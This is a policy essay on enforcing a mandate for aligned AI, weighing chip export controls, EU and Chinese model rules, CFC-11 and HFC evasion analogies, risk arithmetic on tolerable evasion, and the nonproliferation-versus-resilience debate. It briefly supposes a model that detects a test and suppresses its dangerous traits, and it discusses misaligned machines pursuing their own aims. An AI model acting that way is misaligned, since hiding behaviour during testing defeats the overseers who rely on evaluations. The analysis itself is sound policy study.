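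A smuggler could disconnect the chip, so the rule would have to treat a missing response as a warning sign. By then the chip might already be in China, but officials would know who had bought it and could refuse to let that buyer import more. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also use another machine in Malaysia to send the expected responses. Even an accurate report that the chip is in Malaysia would not show who is renting it.

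### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have certainly had to pay more for chips. A company that has to buy on the black market at five times the American price gets a fifth as much computing power for its money. Chinese developers also lacked a good domestic substitute for some time. CNAS identified the hardware used to train 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Some of the others were probably trained on American chips that were legal at the time.

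The new limits on renting may have a larger effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the damage, to get the rule softened, but also a reason to understate it, to reassure its investors.

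The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. In 2024 the best open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, according to an Epoch AI report that Özcan and colleagues cite. Two years later, Chinese companies were publishing many of the leading open models, and the gap was only a few months. Chinese developers may have found more efficient methods, learned from the outputs of American models, or had enough smuggled and rented chips. They might have caught up completely without the controls, but nobody can test this.

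The controls probably raised costs and limited how many large models Chinese companies could train and run, without preventing them from building very capable ones. The same result would be a partial success at best for a mandate on aligned AI, because one capable model is enough to supply every illegal user.

### Rules on models in Europe, China, Britain and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules on models themselves. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, summarise their training data and respect copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

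Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU completed in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed it that summer, while Meta refused. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Özcan and colleagues note that the code concentrates on what developers do before releasing open models because these are hard to monitor afterwards.

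The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and four months is too short to judge the effect. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the model is open, other people would still have their copies.

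China's 2023 rules for public AI services require providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register. The rules apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for dangerous behaviour. China's internet regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. That June, it announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs, in the first phase of a campaign against misuse.

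Those figures show that a government can remove AI products in large numbers when app stores and internet companies cooperate. They do not give an evasion rate, because the regulator punished products for several kinds of violation and many of the products were tiny. Some customers still preferred an unregistered foreign model, and the resellers in Beijing served them by offering access to Claude.

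Britain and the United States have relied more on voluntary measures. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's reporting requirements for advanced AI developers in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues expected a British AI bill in 2025. There was still none at the start of December 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter.

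US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter rules in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would prohibit AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. Enforcers would have only a few large developers to watch, but they would have to test for the precursor traits, and a model that detected the test might suppress them.

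### Fake nudes and the DeepSeek app

Laws against tools for making sexual images come closest to a ban on an unsafe AI product. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children, with up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner used the tool, but police have to find it, which will usually mean searching a device they have seized for another reason. The purpose of such a tool is much easier to prove than misalignment, because its maker has usually trained or advertised it for that use.

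San Francisco's city attorney sued distributors instead. In August 2024 he filed a case against the operators of 16 popular websites that turned ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. By mid-2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, but an operator can reopen under a new name, and people with suitable open models can make the same kind of images at home.

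The blocks on DeepSeek's app had a different purpose, which was to protect users' privacy. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy practices. Throughout, anyone could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, and American cloud companies offered it to their customers.

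The regulators objected to DeepSeek's app sending personal data to China. Running R1 on an Italian server sends none, so it was not really evasion. In South Korea the block achieved its aim, because DeepSeek changed its behaviour to get its users back. A mandate aimed at a misaligned model would be less effective under the same conditions, since a copy on an Italian server would behave as badly as the one in the app.

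### Which control points held?

The table compares the points at which governments, and in a few cases companies, have tried to control AI.

| Control point | Example | Compliance | Where activity moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | American export licences | Mixed: perhaps a third of China's computing power was smuggled | Shell companies, older chips, gaming cards, rented chips |
| Cloud company | The November 2026 rule on remote use | Unknown until 2027 | Possibly to smaller, separate data centres |
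| Model developer | EU AI Act | Most large Western developers signed the code | Users can still get models from developers who did not |
| Model host | Takedowns of Meta's leaked LLaMA | High once Meta complained | File-sharing networks |
| App store | DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea | High | Downloaded weights and other companies' servers |
| Business user | Workplace bans on public AI tools | Low, judging by the survey of cybersecurity leaders | Staff use the banned tools without approval |
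| Private user | Britain's offence of possessing tools for child abuse images | Unknown | Hard to observe |

App stores and model hosts complied most. There are few of them, they have a lot to lose, and removing a product costs them almost nothing. But the rules barely affected whether people could get the model, because the same file was available elsewhere.

The chip controls were evaded far more than the rules against unsafe AI products, but they probably achieved more. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has to smuggle them, rent them or use worse ones, and each option costs money or takes time. Buyers cannot copy a server, so each one that officials intercept leaves them with one fewer. For a safe-AI mandate, the share of sellers who obey may therefore matter less than how easily buyers can replace the products they lose.

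Export controls would not stop the freight company in the earlier examples from using an illegal model, because the contractor could lawfully buy a server in Britain and download the weights. To prevent this, a government would have to rely on business users to comply, and the only available figure on compliance comes from workplace bans. People who break those bans rarely face more than a reprimand, so a company facing a £100,000 loss would have more reason to obey.

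## How much evasion can a rule tolerate?

The European Union's limits on HFCs achieve a lot even with an evasion rate of perhaps 20%, because the harm from a refrigerant is roughly proportional to the amount released. The harm from unsafe AI may not be proportional to use, so a government that got rid of 80% of unsafe systems might prevent most of the harm or hardly any of it.

### What the secret CFC-11 did to the ozone layer

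The secret production of CFC-11 in eastern China was one large case of evasion. In *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere to estimate how long it could delay the ozone layer's recovery. With full compliance, ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level between 2063 and 2067, depending on the measure.

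The extra emissions, about 13 thousand tonnes a year, had made almost no difference by 2018. The larger danger was the gas still inside new foam. Dhomse and colleagues assumed that factories had made nearly 80 thousand tonnes of CFC-11 a year, about six times the extra emissions. If producers phased this out over ten years, ozone recovery would come about two years late. Changing the main assumptions, such as the initial emissions (8 to 18 thousand tonnes a year), moved the date by only about a year either way. In a much worse scenario, which Dhomse and colleagues consider unrealistic, total CFC-11 emissions stayed at 67 thousand tonnes a year and the delay grew to about 18 years.

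For the next few decades, every extra 100 thousand tonnes of CFC-11 thins the Antarctic ozone layer in spring by about 0.6 Dobson units, regardless of who emits it or when. The Dobson unit measures how much ozone lies overhead, and scientists count an area as part of the ozone hole if it has fewer than 220. At that rate, 65 thousand tonnes, the likely total for the first five years, would thin the layer by about 0.4 units. The gas left in eastern China's foam and equipment, up to 112 thousand tonnes, would thin it by up to 0.7 more. Losses this small can still delay recovery by years, because ozone rises very slowly as it approaches its old level.

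The world probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery because emissions fell by 2019. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) estimates that the unreported production of 2012–2019 will delay recovery by up to three years over the poles and about one year globally. It also notes that gaps in monitoring make it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

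Some lawful emissions may do more damage than the secret factories did. The treaty lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann (2026) reports that typically 3.6% of production leaks, compared with 0.5% in the reference case, and that this could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years.

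| Source of extra chlorine | Does the treaty allow it? | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 made secretly in 2012–2019 | No | Up to 3 years at the poles, about 1 year worldwide |
| Secret CFC-11 production for foam, ending over ten years | No | About 2 years in Antarctica |
| Short-lived chlorine gases at their 2016 level | Yes, it does not control them | About 7 years in Antarctica |
| Leaks of chemicals used as raw materials | Yes | 7 years (range 6–11) in the middle latitudes |

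The delays are for different regions, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest lawmakers should worry about exemptions as much as evasion. Under an AI mandate, a certifier who mistakenly approved one popular misaligned model could do more harm than all the contractors selling illegal ones.

### When one failure is enough

Many harms from unsafe AI, probably including bad advice and small frauds, would add up much as the damage from CFCs does. If 1,000 firms ran illegal systems that each did £2,000 of damage a month to strangers, the total would be £2 million a month, and removing 900 of the systems would cut it to £200,000. For harms like these, a government could reasonably stop enforcing once removing one more system cost more than £2,000 a month.

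A disaster such as a released pathogen is different, because even one may be intolerable. Suppose each unsafe system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, independently of the others. With n such systems:

chance of at least one disaster in a year = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Unsafe systems | Average disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
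|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 9.5% |

The average number of disasters falls in proportion to the number of unsafe systems, just as the harm from CFCs falls in proportion to the amount emitted. But the chance of at least one disaster in a year barely falls at first. If each system independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, cutting the number of systems from 10,000 to 1,000 still leaves a 63% chance of at least one. Removing another 900 lowers it to 9.5%.

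A country with 100,000 AI systems might want to keep the yearly risk of a disaster to 1%. If each unsafe system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a year, the country could tolerate about ten of them, an evasion rate of 0.01%. Illegal HFCs probably make up about 20% of the European HFC market, which is 2,000 times that rate. If the chance were one in a million, the country could tolerate 10,000 unsafe systems, or 10%. Nobody knows which estimate of the chance is closer to the truth.

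A period without a disaster does not prove that the risk is low. If 1,000 unsafe systems ran for a year without causing a disaster, each could still have had as much as a 0.3% chance of causing one that year, because at that level of risk there would be a 5% chance that none did. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is not evidence that they are safe.

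The formula also assumes that the systems fail independently, but copies of one model do not. Suppose a single event, such as a faulty software update, had a 0.1% chance each year of making every copy fail at once. Enforcement that cut the number of copies from 1,000 to ten would make the resulting disaster smaller, but its chance would still be 0.1% a year.

### Who would still use unsafe systems?

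The people who stop using unsafe systems after a ban are likely to be the least dangerous. Suppose ten of the 1,000 systems belong to people who want to cause a disaster, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding in a year. The other 990 belong to ordinary businesses, and each has a 0.05% chance of causing one by accident. The average risk is still about 0.1%, but how much a ban reduces the total risk now depends heavily on who obeys it.

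| Who stops | Systems left | Chance of a disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 64% |
| 900 businesses | 100 | 43% |
| All 990 businesses | 10 | 40% |
| Only the ten attackers | 990 | 39% |

A law that eliminated 99% of unsafe use would only lower the risk from 64% to 40%. Police who caught the ten attackers and ignored everybody else would reduce it slightly more. So if deliberate attacks are the main danger, the evasion rate is a poor measure of success, and investigators should spend their time on the few people most likely to attack.

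If misalignment is the main danger, the users who evade the rule may be less dangerous than average. A misaligned model can do the most damage where it controls something important, such as a power grid or a large company's payments. The organisations that run these systems are few, visible and already regulated, so they would probably be among the first to comply. A hobbyist might keep running the same model at home, but it could do less damage there, unless it was capable enough to break into other people's systems over the internet.

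### The case for strict limits

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* sets out the argument for strict limits before rejecting it. Advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Some people will try, existing defences cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Supporters conclude that governments must keep dangerous models from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and requiring safeguards.

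Toner accepts all of the argument except its conclusion. But that conclusion is worth taking seriously, because the examples above show a low tolerance for evasion and nobody can recall model weights once they are released.

Toner objects that the limits would have to cover a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government that cares only about the best models can watch a few companies. But the cost of matching any given model, such as one that can help a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly. If training that model first cost $100 million and the cost fell tenfold each year, it would cost $10,000 after four years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in the soil. Policing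 would become more intrusive and less effective. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models running on people's own machines have already made an approach based on nuclear inspections insufficient.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add a political objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They expect limits on the spread of AI to delay it by a few months at most, because open models follow closely behind closed ones. For a longer delay, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and control access to closed models, and it would face demands for further powers as AI improved. Kapoor and Narayanan cite American controls on encryption software. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages, and opened a criminal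 investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The government later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A mandate to use aligned AI would meet the first condition and, if the concern is attackers, the second, but it would not meet the third if a legislature passed it. Their objection is therefore weaker against a mandate with a clear scope than against an emergency ban, though a mandate that failed could still lead to demands for wider powers.

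### Preparing for models that will spread

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the general case for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and warns that drastic interventions could make matters worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is software that finds security flaws. For years, tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but defenders gained more, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they test, and the tools became a standard part of computer security. In biology, they would concentrate on what an attacker needs besides information. For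 instance, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders, which helps whether or not the customer used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that such transitions can be painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and an attacker can adopt a new tool without waiting for budget or committee approval. Kapoor and Narayanan also say governments have done so little because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, and the American government is not good at that. This weakens their case, because it helps little that resilience would work better than limits if governments cannot organise hospitals to update their software.

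Toner's proposal makes the two approaches depend on each other. Toner calls the time between learning that an ability is coming and its becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer":

length of buffer = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace vulnerable software. Researchers can forecast a dangerous hacking ability six months before the first closed model has it, and open models match that model six months later. This gives the hospitals a 12-month buffer, so they are exposed for a year. Holding back open release for another 12 months or forecasting the ability 12 months earlier would close the gap.

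Toner would have governments use the buffer to train operators of critical infrastructure, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Software companies would build the newest models into widely used security products before attackers could get similar models. Toner says these are only sketches and admits the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

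Delay also has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare. If the spread of a model added a 5% yearly risk of disaster, delaying it by two years would avoid nearly a 10% chance of disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and Toner supports modest delays. Toner has also found that many supporters of strict limits, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two rather than prevent them permanently. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do next year than about how far a government should go to make the delay last.

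Both sides in this debate mostly have deliberate misuse in mind. People have often dealt with criminals getting new tools, but never with machines that are more capable than themselves and pursue their own aims. Toner says the argument for adaptation doesn't cover the danger from such machines, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against it. So if a mandate is aimed at misalignment, the case for resilience is weaker and the case for controlling the most capable models is stronger.

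### Could aligned systems contain a few unsafe ones?

If most organisations obeyed a mandate, aligned systems would greatly outnumber unsafe ones and might keep them in check. The aligned systems could look for flaws in software, block suspicious payments and help design vaccines. They might also be more capable than ageing illegal copies. Toner thinks this defence could work to some extent in some cases, as one part of adaptation.

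Numbers may not be enough, though, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If defences stop 99% of attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. Better AI might raise the share stopped to 99.99%, which would lower that chance to 1%. But if AI also let attackers make 10,000 attempts instead of 100, the chance would return to 63%.

Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage probably depends on the field. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every customer, which favours the defender as long as customers install it. Biology may favour the attacker, as Dario Amodei argued in the dispute over open weights. Aligned systems might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

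Defenders may also share a weakness. If most companies used the same certified model, an attacker who found a way to deceive it could use it against all of them. A regulator could reduce this risk by certifying several independently developed models, though each one would need testing.

Even imperfect defences would let a government tolerate more evasion. In the first example, with 1,000 equally dangerous systems, removing 90% of them lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 63% to 9.5%. Defences that prevented 90% of disasters would have the same effect without removing any systems. Doing both would lower the chance to 1%, which enforcement alone could achieve only by removing 99% of the systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI.

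Defences help most where enforcement is weakest. In the second example, all 990 businesses obeyed the law, but the chance of a disaster was still 40% because the ten attackers ignored it. If defences stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance would fall to about 5%.
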